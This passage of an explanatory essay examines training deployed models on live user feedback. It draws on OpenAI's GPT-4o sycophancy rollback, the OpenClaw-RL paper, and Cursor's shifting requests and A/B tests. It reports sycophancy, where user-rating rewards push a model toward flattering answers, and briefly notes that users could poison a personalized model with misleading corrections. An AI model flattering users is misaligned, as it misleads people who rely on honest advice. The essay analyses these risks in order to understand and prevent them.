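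A small example shows how an extra reward can reverse a model's preference. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings, the totals are:

honest answer = 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w

Training favours the honest answer when w is below 0.5 and the flattering one when it is above. Each reward can be reasonable by itself, but a modest change in their relative weight can change which answer is favoured.

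Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

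The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and will add tests for sycophancy.

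Rollback was fairly simple because the previous version was known and still available. A continuously updated model would be harder to restore. The rollback began four days after the rollout began, and in that time a five-hour cycle could have produced 19 checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before. If a fault had grown gradually, the developer would first have to find the last good checkpoint. Restoring it would also remove anything useful the model had learned since, and further training would recreate the fault unless the developer corrected the reward.

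### Learning from the next message

Most users never press a rating button, but many explain what they want in their next message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open system that learns from these replies. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's computer.

After each response, a judge model reads the user's next message or the output of a tool, then scores the response as +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a short hint. For "you should have checked the file first", the hint would be to check the file before answering. Training then uses the hint much as SDPO uses written feedback, lowering the probability of tokens that look like mistakes once the hint is in the prompt.

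The score is available more often than the hint, because a message such as "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, but the hint gives more detailed guidance. Training combines the two and updates the model after every 16 samples. A poor hint can cause unstable updates, so the system generates up to three hints and chooses the one that least changes the model's most likely tokens. It also limits how much any one token can contribute to an update.

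Wang and colleagues tested the system with users simulated by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated this preference in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before a 4-billion-parameter model satisfied the preference in its first response three times in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions, so lower is better. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that leave the weights unchanged.

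| Method | All three users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked much better than using either alone. But weight updates beat the memory systems only when the three users shared a model. With one user at a time, the two approaches performed almost identically.

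The researchers suggest that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. Another possible reason is that three users produce 16 samples faster than one does, so the shared model has had more updates by each user's tenth session. Giving the single-user models the same number of updates per session would help separate these explanations.

Sharing weights could also cause conflicts between users, which this test largely avoids because the three users gave the model different kinds of task and it could learn a different style for each. If two students did the same homework and only one disliked bold text, the shared model could not reliably satisfy both without knowing who was asking. Keeping a separate memory for each user would avoid this problem.

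The preferences were also simple and never changed. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and a comment counted as friendly if it contained phrases such as "well done!". These criteria measure how fast a model picks up a style, but not whether the homework or the grading is correct. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about robustness to input drift. A test in which the teacher later asked for blunt comments would come closer to measuring it, because the model would have to replace what it had learned.

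Wang and colleagues also warn that users could poison the model with misleading corrections or malicious instructions, and that a personalized model may store private information in its weights. A developer can delete a bad or private entry from a memory system much more easily than they can remove its effects from the weights.

### How an updated model changes its own inputs

Users tend to bring harder tasks to a model that handles the easy ones well, and Cursor has seen this in its requests. Naman Jain reports that CursorBench tasks roughly doubled in lines of code and number of files between the first version and the third. Cursor also says developers increasingly ask agents to run long commands, monitor experiments and analyse data.

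OpenAI observed a similar change before the GPT-4o rollback. It says people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about someone's health or marriage than in one about a spreadsheet, so the same degree of sycophancy can become more dangerous as requests change.

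Neither company has shown that its updates caused these changes. Rival models also improved, and users learned more about what such tools can do. To show cause, a company would have to give randomly chosen groups of users different update schedules and compare what they asked for over the following months.

The mix of users also affects the feedback. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Oskar Schulz, 2025) summarizes a University of Chicago study of tens of thousands of Cursor users. Junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the agent acceptance rate was higher by about 6% of the average rate.

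An accept rate can rise without any improvement in the model if the mix of users changes. Suppose senior developers accept 50% of an agent's edits and junior developers accept 40%. If the senior share of users rises from half to 70%, the overall rate goes from 45% to 47%, a relative increase of about 4%. An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users at random, but it can still affect a comparison of this month's figures with last month's.

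Measured satisfaction can rise further when dissatisfied users leave. If 80 of 100 users are satisfied and the other 20 stop using the product, satisfaction among the remaining users is 100%. Training then gets no more feedback from those 20, and later updates may suit them even less. This is the feedback cycle that performative prediction describes, with the added problem that the users who left are missing from the data.

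Longer tasks also change the timing of feedback. Users currently react to most edits within an hour, according to Jackson and colleagues, who expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time. This would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. If a user takes six hours to respond and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five, the reaction always concerns an older model. Cursor would then have to slow its releases or accept some off-policy data.

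Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5 still describes releasing improved checkpoints several times a day but gives no new A/B results for live training.

### The comparison with a long-frozen model

Cursor's published figures compare Tab with the previous Tab model, and Composer 1.5 with a control whose age is unclear. They don't show how the original weights would perform on requests users send months later. A series of successful A/B tests can't show this either, because each test measures performance on the requests sent while it runs.

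Suppose versions B and C are successive updates of version A, with these success rates:

| | Requests in March | Requests in June |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 58% |
| Version B | 65% | 50% |
| Version C | – | 55% |

In a hypothetical example, model B beats model A by 5 points in March, and model C beats B by 5 points in June. Both updates pass their tests, but users in June would be better off with A than with C, because B became less robust to the new requests and C recovered only part of the loss. Nothing suggests that Cursor's models follow this pattern, but the published results would look the same if they did.

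The frozen model would also need the current prompts and tools, since these affect the results. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) offers a rough comparison from experiments with 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Switching to a stronger language model changed user satisfaction by 6–8%, while modifying features such as planning and memory changed it by less than 3%. Switching models is a larger step than updating one, so the benefit of an update could be closer to that of improving such features.

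Cursor could test an old Tab model without showing its suggestions to anyone by running the old and current models on the same recent requests and comparing their predictions with what the programmer typed next. The sample should include only randomly chosen moments when Tab showed nothing, because programmers who see a suggestion may write something different. Repeating the test every month with the same old model would show whether the current model's lead grows or shrinks as programmers' work changes.
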